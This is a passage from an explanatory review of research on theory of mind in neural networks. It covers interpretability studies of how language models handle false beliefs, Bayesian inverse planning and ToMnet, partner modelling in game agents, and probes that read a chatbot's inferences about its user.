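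A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation differed from the current state of the world. These heads had a causal role whether the representation was a character's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the word for the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may solve classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting that a representation no longer matches reality, and argues against the explanations that it relies on memorized stories or on a mechanism used only for minds.

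The later heads could be carrying out the answer lookback, since Prakash and colleagues found evidence of that step in the same model. Sahin's result is the most direct evidence so far for a general mechanism, but it comes from one model and needs replication. It also doesn't rule out other components that matter only for beliefs, working alongside the heads that matter for both beliefs and photographs.

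### How a localizer works in a language model

Neuroscientists use the photograph stories to find brain regions that respond more to thoughts about minds than to thoughts about other representations. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted this kind of test, called a localizer, to language models. They began with language, using 240 sentences as targets and 240 strings of nonsense words as controls, each 12 words long.

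A unit, in this method, is one of the numbers in the vector that a layer outputs. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 units. For every unit, the researchers compared its activations on the two kinds of stimulus using Welch's t:

t = (mean on targets − mean on controls) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

Here s_T and s_C are the standard deviations within each kind, and n_T and n_C are the numbers of stimuli. The researchers took the units with the highest t as candidates, set them to zero, and checked whether this did more harm than setting random units to zero.

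The method worked very well for language. Disabling the 0.125% of units it selected caused a large drop on language tests, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. With 1% disabled, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool".

The results for theory of mind were much less clear. AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialized units in four models and no such specialization in the others. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe this result as a lack of strong evidence and note that the set of stories was very small.

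The right units are hard to find with a small set of stories. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on belief stories and 0.9 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. With 100 stories of each kind, its t-statistic is about 4.2, and only about two of Llama-3-8B's units would score that high by chance. With ten of each kind, its t-statistic is about 1.3, which roughly 13,000 units would reach by chance. A list of the top 1% (about 1,300 units) could then easily leave out this unit and include many irrelevant ones.

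In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) contrasted ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories to locate belief-related units in 11 language models and five models that also take images. On three false-belief benchmarks, disabling the top 1% of units did not lower the language models' accuracy significantly more than disabling random units or the least responsive ones. The researchers also located units for mathematics by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. These units mattered more for the false-belief benchmarks than the units located with the belief stories.

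Noisy selection could explain much of this result, so it doesn't necessarily show that the models have no mechanism for minds. A localizer selects units that respond differently to the two kinds of story, and some of those units may not affect the answer. For example, a unit that detects people's names will be more active in Tom's story than in the one about the bus schedule.

The photograph control can also hide a general mechanism. If a model uses the same mechanism for beliefs and photographs, that mechanism will be about equally active in both tasks, and the subtraction will remove it. The activity that remains may have little to do with solving either task. A general mechanism would therefore explain a failed localizer, but so would using too few stories.

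### A larger localizer

Because there were too few stories, Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,400 new ones, modeled on materials that had worked in brain imaging studies. They wanted to know whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what speakers intend beyond their literal words, as with irony.

The stories covered beliefs, communication, moral responsibility and economic games. The games provided an especially close control. In one, Nora intends to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro, and he angrily rejects it. The test version asks what Ben believes about Nora, while the control version tells the same story but asks how much money Ben will have. A unit that only detects people or emotions in the story should respond about equally to both.

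The researchers used several methods, called localizers, to select units in 20 models, and disabled at most 1% of each model's units. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units whose responses had differed least between target and control stories. The table gives their regression estimates, averaged over models and localizers, which are not percentage points.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | 95% credible interval |
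|---|---|---|
| Drop on theory-of-mind tasks | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra drop compared with disabling control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Drop on pragmatic tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra drop compared with disabling control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Drop on general language tests | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Drop on pragmatic tasks minus drop on language tests | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

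The localized units mattered only slightly more than the control units. Regressions of this kind normally use log-odds. On that scale, a drop of 0.25 would take an accuracy of 70% to about 64.5%, while a drop of 0.06 would take it to about 69%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from disabling that many units, whichever ones they are.

The comparison with general language ability is also inconclusive. The interval for the language tests includes both zero and drops larger than the one estimated for theory of mind. There was no credible support for the prediction that performance would drop more on pragmatic tasks than on language tests.

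Disabling the units selected by the localizers did more harm than disabling control units, mainly for the localizers based on beliefs and economic games. A stricter version of the belief localizer kept a unit only if it distinguished every type of target story from every type of control story, including those about outdated records. About half of these units were also selected by the simpler method, and there was no credible difference in harm between disabling one method's units and disabling the other's. This is modest evidence that something besides a general response to outdated information contributes to the models' performance on these tasks.

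They also gave some of the models an entity-tracking task, which requires following the state of things through a text. Disabling the localized units harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics, but did not affect other tasks as consistently. These units may therefore also help a model remember which object is in which box. Theory of mind and pragmatics could share them because both require keeping track of people and things, and neither would need a special representation of minds.

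Their comparison of answers from 48 models has a similar limitation. Models that scored higher on theory of mind also tended to score higher on pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. But better entity tracking could improve both scores.

### Damage from very few parameters

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed a tiny share of the weights instead of disabling units. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study that August as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. A press text in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* describes these weights as a small, specialized set for theory-of-mind reasoning. The abstract printed with it makes the weights seem less specialized, since it reports that changing them also impairs language understanding.

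To find sensitive weights, Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly the model's error on theory-of-mind examples depended on each one. For weight i, the estimate is

sensitivity(i) = (1/n) × Σ gᵢ²

where gᵢ is the slope of the error on one example with respect to that weight, and the sum runs over n examples. They chose the most sensitive weights and excluded any that were also among the most important for predicting ordinary text. They then set the chosen weights to the average of the others in the same matrix.

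Changing as little as 0.001% of weights could lower scores on Kosinski's stories considerably. In the preprint, average scores fell by 6 to 23 percentage points in 13 of the 14 models that use rotary positional encoding, a common way of marking word order, and barely changed in the other, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Random changes did not have these effects. However, Wu and colleagues tried changing different numbers of weights and reported the setting that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, so these drops are the largest they found rather than typical ones.

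The separate scores suggest that the damage was not specific to false beliefs. Qwen2-7B's score on false-belief stories with misleading labels rose slightly, from 50% to 52.5%, while its scores on the three true-belief controls fell by 20 to 35 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 87.5% to 96% on the false-belief versions of these stories, but fell from 41% to 17% when the character had looked into the container. It had apparently become more likely to answer as if characters were mistaken, as GPT-3.5 did in Ullman's altered stories. Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning, however, fell from 66% to 32% on the false-belief versions.

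The models also became worse at copying text, especially long repeated sequences, and most scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They usually predicted ordinary text about as well as before, though Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about a fifth. Wu and colleagues note that the biggest MMLU losses were in subjects such as business ethics, which they consider related to theory of mind. But a question about business ethics need not involve anyone's beliefs, so this is weak evidence that the effect was specific to theory of mind.

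The proposed explanation is general, too. Rotary encoding rotates pairs of numbers in every query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position. When attention compares a query at position i with a key at position j, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance j − i, so attention can take distance into account. The sensitive weights were larger in the matrices that produce queries and keys than in the other matrices, and there they mainly affected the pairs with the largest activations.

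Changing them also disrupted the "attention sink", the tendency of many heads to put spare attention on the first token of the text. Where the sink shifted, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°, and both vectors became slightly shorter. Based on these averages, their dot product, which determines attention, would fall from about 22 to about 18. Attention then goes to other tokens. One head that had attended to words like "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

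A model that attends to the wrong parts of a text will have trouble with any task that depends on finding the right place in it, from copying a sequence to recalling whether Sam looked into the bag. Jamba-1.5-Mini doesn't use rotary encoding, and its average score on Kosinski's stories rose slightly after the same procedure, from 61.8% to 63.4%. This supports a link between the sensitive weights and how a model encodes position, and gives no reason to think that those weights store knowledge about minds.

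### Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer

The best evidence for some specialization comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, physical reasoning, and social reasoning. Every task consisted of pairs of inputs with different right answers. In one social pair, Ali has just won a competition in one input and just lost it in the other, and the model has to say how he feels.

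Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which a localizer doesn't measure. They looked at the neurons inside the feed-forward networks and gave each one a score:

score = (activation on one input − activation on the other) × slope of the answer with respect to the activation

The slope measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change with a small change in the neuron's activation. If the activation is 2.0 when Ali wins and 0.5 when he loses, and the slope is 0.1, the score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron whose activation differs greatly between the inputs but doesn't affect the answer scores zero.

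The 0.1% of neurons most important to each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. To test whether these neurons affected performance, the researchers replaced their activations with those from the other input in the pair. Replacing the activations for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks outside the domain. The separation was clearer for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks outside the domain.

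Shared vocabulary could explain part of this, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. But GPT-2, an old model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. If vocabulary explained the whole pattern, GPT-2 should also have separated social from physical reasoning, provided it represents those words well enough. Directly controlling for similarity of meaning also left some of the overlap unexplained.

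These results make it likely that large models have some neurons that matter more for social questions than for others. They are weaker evidence about beliefs, because only one of the nine social tasks concerns beliefs. Three concern emotions, two social relations, two norms and one goals. A neuron that links winning with joy would count as social even if it didn't help the model work out where Tom thinks his keys are. None of the 46 tasks involves an outdated photograph or record. The closest are probably the coding tasks in which a model has to follow the value of a variable, but the averages across domains don't show how much the neurons for those tasks overlap with the neurons for the belief task.

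### Three readings of the evidence

Models may have a mechanism specific to minds that helps them attribute beliefs but isn't needed to reason about outdated photographs. Han and colleagues' social neurons are compatible with this, as is the small extra harm that Tsvilodub and colleagues found. Neither result establishes it, because the first study had no photograph control and the units in the second also mattered for entity tracking.

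Alternatively, models may use general machinery for social purposes. Sahin's heads, the harm to entity tracking and the broad damage in Wu and colleagues' study all suggest this, as does Steele's report that models use one format for beliefs, fiction and counterfactuals. Even then, the models' belief attributions would still be real. A general mechanism that reliably keeps Tom's belief separate from the facts represents his belief, just as someone can use ordinary arithmetic to work out another person's debts.

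A mixture of general and mind-specific mechanisms seems most likely at present. General attention heads could find the relevant event and keep the old location separate from the new one, while feed-forward neurons supply knowledge about people, such as that they see only what is in view or get angry when someone cheats them. This would help reconcile Sahin's results, which concern attention heads, with those of Han and colleagues, which concern feed-forward neurons. But a mixture is also the easiest explanation to fit to the data, because it is compatible with almost any partial overlap.

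A better experiment would put a person and a camera in the same story. Tom leaves his keys in the bowl, a camera photographs the hall, and Mia moves the keys to the drawer. Experimenters could separately vary whether Tom sees the move and whether the camera takes the picture before or after it, so Tom could be right while the photograph is outdated, or the other way round. The model would have to say where Tom thinks the keys are, where the photograph shows them, and where they really are.

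Researchers could use some of these stories to find the heads and neurons that affect the answers about Tom or the photograph, and then disable them in new stories. The three readings predict different results:

| Reading | Components that matter only for Tom's belief | Components that matter for both Tom's belief and the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Specific mechanism | Enough to account for most belief attribution | Mainly those needed to read the story |
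| General mechanism | None that hold up in new stories | Nearly all those that keep old and new locations apart |
| Mixture | Some, mainly for knowledge about people | Some, mainly for finding and selecting information |

The questions about Tom and the photograph would need to be equally difficult for the intact model, because any disturbance tends to reduce performance more on a harder task. It would also help to find the opposite pattern, in which other components matter for the photograph but not for Tom, because general difficulty could not easily explain both patterns.

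Swapping activations would be a more direct test. In one story, Tom watches Mia move the keys from the bowl to the drawer, so the right answer about his belief is "drawer". In another, someone moves a bicycle after it has been photographed. Researchers would copy the output of the relevant heads from the bicycle story into Tom's. If the heads carry a general signal for "use the outdated version", the model should answer "bowl", even though the bicycle story contains no bowl and no character with a false belief. If the heads handle only photographs, the answer should stay "drawer". Some versions should mention the new location before the old one, to rule out a signal that means "use the first place mentioned".

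Even this experiment would cover only part of theory of mind. A photograph can misrepresent where the keys are, but it has no desires, so comparing people with photographs can't show whether models have mechanisms specific to representing other agents' desires.

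## How do networks infer and represent what others want?

An observer has to infer what someone wants from what the person does. The standard formal account of this inference is inverse planning, which finds a goal that would make the observed actions reasonable, the reverse of finding actions that would reach a given goal. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues built on this idea in their work on Bayesian theory of mind, which *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes as recovering goals and beliefs from observed behavior.

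### From actions to goals

Inverse planning applies Bayes' rule to behavior:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way, and the last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a woman leaves her house for either the bakery or the library, and both seem equally likely. She turns left, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she wanted the bakery and 0.2 if she wanted the library. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.10, so the probability that she wants the bakery is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If her next step has the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the products become 0.32 and 0.02, and the probability of the bakery rises to 0.32 / 0.34, or about 0.94.

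The 0.8 has to come from a model of how people plan. A common choice is to assume that people usually, but not always, take the better action:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If turning left is one unit better than turning right for someone going to the bakery, they turn left with probability 0.80 when β = 1.39. When β = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.62, so the observer learns less from each step.

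### Why beliefs and desires must be inferred together

An action depends on beliefs as well as desires, so the full calculation is about pairs:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

For example, John goes out, leaving his cat in a basket. While he is out, Mark may have moved the cat to a box where John also keeps a sweater. John comes home and walks to the box. We assume that all four combinations in the table seemed equally likely before he walked there.

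| John wants | John thinks the cat is in | Chance that he walks to the box | Probability after he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | The box | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| The cat | The basket | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| The sweater | The box | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| The sweater | The basket | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Three of the pairs explain the walk equally well. The probability that John thinks the cat is in the box is now 0.64, but it would be 0.90 if the observer knew that he wanted the cat. Suppose he also calls the cat's name on the way, which he would do with probability 0.9 if he wanted the cat and 0.1 if he wanted the sweater. The call is direct evidence only about his desire, but it raises the probability that he thinks the cat is in the box to 0.83. An observer who inferred his belief before his desire would miss this increase.

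Observing more of an agent's behavior doesn't always settle what it wants. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) equates inferring mental states from behavior with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards an agent is pursuing. It concludes that this method cannot fully recover mental states.

### ToMnet

An inverse-planning model needs a programmer to specify how agents plan, and the inference can take a lot of computation. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what agents would do from examples of their behavior. The agents were simple programs that moved around an 11-by-11 grid containing walls and colored objects. ToMnet has three parts:

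- The **character network** turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total summarizes what this agent is generally like.
- The **mental-state network** takes that summary and the current episode so far, and produces a second summary of the agent's present state.
- The **prediction network** takes both summaries and the current grid. It predicts the agent's next step, which object the agent will take and which squares it will visit.

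The researchers trained all three parts together. ToMnet received no information about agents' rewards or how they chose their actions, so it could improve its predictions only by learning from their behavior. In Bayesian terms, its weights hold a prior about agents in general, and each summary holds what it has inferred about one agent.

The first experiment used agents without goals, which chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Some groups contained agents that nearly always repeated one action, and others contained more varied agents. After n observations of the same action, Bayes' rule gives that action a probability of

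(α + n) / (5α + n)

where α is small for repetitive groups and large for varied ones. A single observation should therefore raise the prediction from 20% to 96% when α is 0.01, but only to 25% when α is 3. ToMnet's predictions approximated the Bayesian ones, although nobody had programmed the rule into it.

The next agents had goals, set by each agent's own rewards for four objects. Usually one object was worth far more to an agent than the others. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.01, and the agents planned the best route. Given one past episode of an agent's behavior, ToMnet made predictions that broadly matched what the agent did in a new grid. When the researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent's character to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object had similar summaries. ToMnet had therefore represented preferences, even though it was trained only to predict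 behavior.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for moving to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, so those agents generally took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new grid. If an agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again. Inverse planning would also imply that taking a nearby green object is weak evidence of a preference for green.

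Another experiment trained ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents and tested it on another 120. Some agents could not see the grid, some could see part of it but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, which followed walls in opposite directions. When the researchers gave the prediction network the average summary of one group and then of the other, the predicted direction of travel changed. This is good evidence that ToMnet uses its character summaries, though its design makes this hard to avoid, because information from past episodes can reach the predictions only through them.

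### Did ToMnet learn that agents can be mistaken?

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues made the agents visit a star before taking their preferred object. Each time an agent reached the star, the other four objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. The agents in the main test could see only a 5-by-5 area around them, so they often missed the swap and headed for the object's old location, as Sally does in the Sally-Anne test.

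In a hand-built version of the Sally-Anne test, an agent saw the blue object it wanted, then moved on to the star. A swap within two squares made the agents much less likely to turn back, while a swap farther away made no difference. ToMnet, which received the whole grid, predicted the same pattern for agents it had not trained on. However, its predictions changed less sharply with distance, and it assigned some probability to agents reacting to swaps they couldn't see.

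The pattern also appeared when ToMnet's training included no swaps, so it can't have come from memorizing examples of agents that missed one. Still, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the gap* that networks might pass simulated false-belief tests more simply, by using positions and distances, though the paper doesn't claim to show that any network did so. ToMnet could have done this because the agents' field of view was a square centered on them. The rule "agents don't know about changes they can't see" therefore gives the same predictions as "changes more than two squares away don't affect the next step."

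Another result suggests that ToMnet did not apply a single distance cutoff to all agents. When the researchers mixed agents with different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past behavior how far each one could see and adjusted its predictions. It could still have learned a different cutoff for each kind of agent. Walls that block sight would provide a better test, since an object two squares away behind a wall is close but hidden.

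The evidence that ToMnet infers goals is stronger than the evidence that it infers beliefs. Studies of goals need their own controls, because an agent that has gone left eight times may want the object on the left or may just tend to go left. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests whether a model expects an agent to seek the same object rather than the same place. According to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), the benchmark also tests whether a model keeps different agents' preferences separate, since a model might otherwise treat an object as attractive to everyone. ToMnet's grids had similar controls. Objects were placed randomly each time and different agents wanted different ones, so neither a habit of going to one place nor a universally attractive object could explain ToMnet's success.

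Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict beliefs directly. They had the agents report where they thought each object was and used these reports as labels. The reports did not affect the agents' choices. The researchers doubt that the method would scale, because labels of other people's beliefs are rarely available. Learning about beliefs can help a network predict actions, but the known benefit is small. In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024), the largest gain was from 67.57% to 69.45%, for a network that learned to predict both an agent's beliefs and its intentional behavior.

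### Agents that work with a partner

ToMnet only observes, whereas an agent with a partner can use what it infers to choose its own actions. Some researchers train a network to identify a partner's intentions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, uses labels to train a network in Overcooked, a game in which players make soup together. The network estimates the probability that a partner intends a specific action, such as picking up an onion. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet's design to teams. Neither design can show whether a network would develop a model of its partner without being trained to do so.

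Good teamwork wouldn't show that an agent represents what others want, so the evidence has to come from inside the agent. Gurney cites simulations in which very simple programs coordinate and cooperate, and Aru and colleagues note that "repeat what the other player did last" works well in some games.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues looked for such evidence in agents rewarded only for their team's success in Overcooked (*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, 2025). The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers called a hidden state from one moment to the next. Their partners could prepare ingredients and serve soup, but differed in how fast they did each job. The agent chose which job its partner did, so it could make more soup by working out which one the partner did faster.

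The researchers trained linear probes to read a partner's speed at each job from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent worked with the partner. It was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, lower for agents that had trained with only one partner, and lowest for agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign the jobs. Keeping track of differences between partners was less useful to an agent that couldn't act on them.

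But probe accuracy also rose in the two comparison groups. An agent that has met only one partner has had no chance to learn how partners differ, but its hidden state still reflects recent events, which differ between fast and slow partners. The difference in accuracy between the groups is therefore better evidence of a learned partner model than any one group's accuracy.

The agents' behavior also suggests that they used this information. They tended to give each partner the job it was faster at, even when the partner's speeds hadn't occurred in training. In one experiment, the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through a 600-step episode. Soup production recovered, and the agent shifted its partner's work from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes played entirely with the second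 kind of partner.

Even agents that couldn't see their partner adapted to its competence. They averaged 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

These results leave open whether the agents used the information that the probes read. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't edit the hidden states, but they suggest moving a hidden state from one episode to another as future work. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test of this kind on an agent's plans for its own moves. The researchers added a probe's vector for "never" to squares on a short route and its vector for "down" to a square elsewhere, and these edits changed the agent's plan and behavior. A similar test in Overcooked would be to write "fast at serving" into the agent's hidden state and check whether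 the agent then sends a slow server to serve.

Even a successful edit would show only that the agent represents what its partner can do. The agent chose its partner's current job, so it didn't need to infer the partner's goal.

#### Removing a signal from messages between players

Researchers have run a causal test on language models that play games, though it isn't clear what the edited signal represents. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten-round games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In half the games, the players exchanged nonbinding one-sentence messages before each round. The messages reduced the average rate at which players changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%.

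For two of the models, Qwen and Falcon, the researchers found the direction in the activations that separated messages proposing mutual benefit from messages putting the sender first. They balanced the examples by the partner's last action, so that the direction wouldn't merely reflect what the partner had just done. They then removed it each time a model chose an action:

new activation = activation − (activation · d) × d

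where d is the direction, scaled to length 1. The models changed their actions more often, so the direction affected how they played. It might carry what the partner seems to want, but it might also carry the cooperative tone of the messages or the model's own leaning towards one action. To separate these, researchers would need cases in which the wording sounds cooperative but the partner's aim is selfish.

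### Reading desires from dialogue

People often reveal what they want in conversation, and a chat model has to infer its user's intent from what the user says. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) studied what Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represent about the speakers in negotiations and attempts at persuasion. In the negotiations, two people bargain over food, water and firewood.

Li and colleagues used two copies of the same model, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processed the dialogue. They took its activations at one layer, inserted them into the decoder, and asked the decoder about the speakers, for example whether each one's desire for firewood was high, medium or low. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3's answers about one of the two negotiators. The "No transfer" row is labeled "Base" in the paper and presumably gives the model's accuracy when it reads the dialogue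 directly.

| Encoder layer | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 19.6% | 39.8% | 18.0% |
| 0 | 24.1% | 37.4% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 40.8% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 23.2% | 39.0% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 22.4% | 5.8% |
| 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. But the decoder is a complete language model, so it can infer a desire itself if the transferred activations preserve what the speakers said, and early activations are still close to the original words. For desire, accuracy at layer 0 is already near the "no transfer" figure, before the encoder has done much processing, as we would expect if the decoder did most of the inference.

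The same explanation would account for the decline at later layers. Activations there increasingly serve to predict the next word, and the decoder may be unable to use them. Low accuracy at layer 24 therefore doesn't show that the encoder no longer represents what the speaker wants. It also doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues or Prakash and colleagues, who found information about characters' beliefs in the middle layers using methods that rely less on a decoder to make inferences.

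Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on Qwen2.5's activations, and these too found the most information in early layers. A classifier can do much less inference than a whole model, so this result better supports their conclusion. But people often name what they want when bargaining, so a classifier could detect the word "firewood" without detecting a desire for it. Dialogues in which both speakers mention firewood but only one needs it would help rule this out.

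Llama-3's answers about persuaders were most accurate at layer 2 for belief, layer 4 for desire and layer 6 for intention. Li and colleagues compare this order to human cognitive development. Each peak was only about one percentage point above the next-best layer, so the order could easily be noise.

#### Training the model to make desires readable

The second stage of CoSToM trains small added matrices in the encoder's early layers until the decoder answers correctly. Li and colleagues call this steering, but it is fine-tuning, since training changes how the encoder processes every dialogue. Accuracy on the first negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 2.4% to 51.5%. The model can therefore learn to represent the answer in a form the decoder can use, but this result doesn't show that the original model already did so.

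The training also improved the replies the decoder wrote when it received the encoder's activations. On 100 negotiation dialogues, human judges rated Llama-3's reasoning about mental states at 0.165 out of 1 without CoSToM and 0.485 with it. A version that was trained on the same questions and wrote out its estimate of the other person's mental state before replying scored 0.360. So information about what people want can improve a model's replies. The comparison can't show how the original model produced its replies, because the training changed the encoder and CoSToM uses an unusual two-model arrangement to generate text.

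### How the evidence compares with that for beliefs

Researchers have studied how language models represent other agents' desires less than how they represent beliefs, and the evidence on desires is weaker. Nguyen's survey of theory of mind in language models (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, ed. Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that use probes to read belief states and steering to change answers, but mentions no equivalent for desires. For beliefs, researchers have also traced several steps of the computation by swapping activations between matched stories. CoSToM has no such matched pairs, and its decoder could be doing the inference itself.

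The evidence that networks represent others' goals is better outside language models. ToMnet infers agents' preferences from very little behavior and has been shown to use its summaries of agents, although its designers built it to do so. The distance problem affects the evidence that ToMnet represents false beliefs, but not its predictions about which objects agents prefer. In agents trained only to succeed at a task, the clearest finding is about a partner's abilities.

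Part of the imbalance may come from the tests. False beliefs are convenient to test because what Sally thinks differs from what is true. A desire can't be false in that way, so the closest equivalent is a conflict between what two people want. Researchers could write two negotiations that differ only in who needs what. In the first, Alice needs firewood and Bob needs water, and in the second, their needs are swapped. Researchers could then copy the activations that seem to carry Alice's desire from one run to the other. If the model represents her desire separately from Bob's, its prediction of which offer she will accept should change, while its prediction for Bob should stay the same.

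## What does a chat model infer about its user, and does it act on it?

A chat model's user is also an agent whose beliefs and goals affect what happens next. The model can learn about the user only from the user's messages and any details a company adds to the prompt. Researchers use the term "user model" for the information inside a chat model about who its user is and what that user believes and wants. Most of their experiments concern traits such as age, gender and income, which are easier to check than beliefs.

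*From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) describes a conversation in Portuguese in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, and then used a feminine adjective. The switch could come from a record of the user's gender or from a direct association between the word "dress" and feminine endings.

### What a text reveals about its author

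*Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested how much a model can infer about a writer when asked. GPT-3.5-turbo read about 300 words of essays from dating profiles written in 2012 and had to name one trait of the author. The table compares the model with a baseline that used only how common each answer was.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% |
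| College education | 79% | 56% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 66% | 53% |
| Sexual orientation | 67% | 93% |

The model did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation because it guessed uncommon answers too often. On age, it was right more often than the baseline, but its probabilities were slightly less useful than the baseline's because its confidence matched its accuracy poorly.

Removing profiles that contained words indicating the author's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%, so obvious giveaways don't explain the result. Memorized profiles don't explain it either, since accuracy was still 80% on student essays too recent to be in the training data.

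This shows what a model can infer about the trait when asked, but it may not make the same inference while helping someone with a recipe.

### Probes and a dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what a chat model infers about its user without being asked. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they had a language model role-play users with known traits and trained linear probes to read those traits from an open-source chat model's activations. *Language Models Model Us* reports that the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

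Chen and colleagues then built TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard that displays the probes' readings and lets the user change them. When 19 people tried it, the readings were right about 55% of the time early in a chat and about 80% later, averaged over the four traits. The participants could see the readings as they typed, so some may have changed how they wrote.

The readings can also change on very little evidence. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, reports that the message "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age reading from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult". A probe has to divide its probability among the categories it was trained on, so it produces a reading even if the model has inferred nothing about the user's age.

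Viégas and Wattenberg, who supervised the work on the dashboard, tested whether the probe for socioeconomic status responds to the user or only to the user's words. One set of messages followed the pattern "I have a Rolls-Royce car", with brands ranging from Kia to Rolls-Royce. Another used the same brands in the pattern "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car". A probe that only detects expensive brands should give the same reading for both sets, whereas one that reads something about the user should respond much more to the first. Viégas and Wattenberg take their results as evidence that the probe reads something about the user. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", which is evidence about the user's background, though weaker than a statement that the user owns one.

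They then changed the activations along the direction the probe had found. A user from Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. With the reading at "middle", the chatbot said that plenty of airlines offered direct or connecting flights. With the reading at "low", it said that there were no direct flights. At most one of these answers can be right, so the change affected the chatbot's factual claims as well as its recommendations. This single example doesn't show how often such changes happen.

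### Beliefs about the user that show in behavior

Chen and colleagues scored their probes against the traits each user was meant to have. But a model can infer the wrong trait, and a probe that outputs the intended one would then be scored as correct even though it misses what the model inferred.

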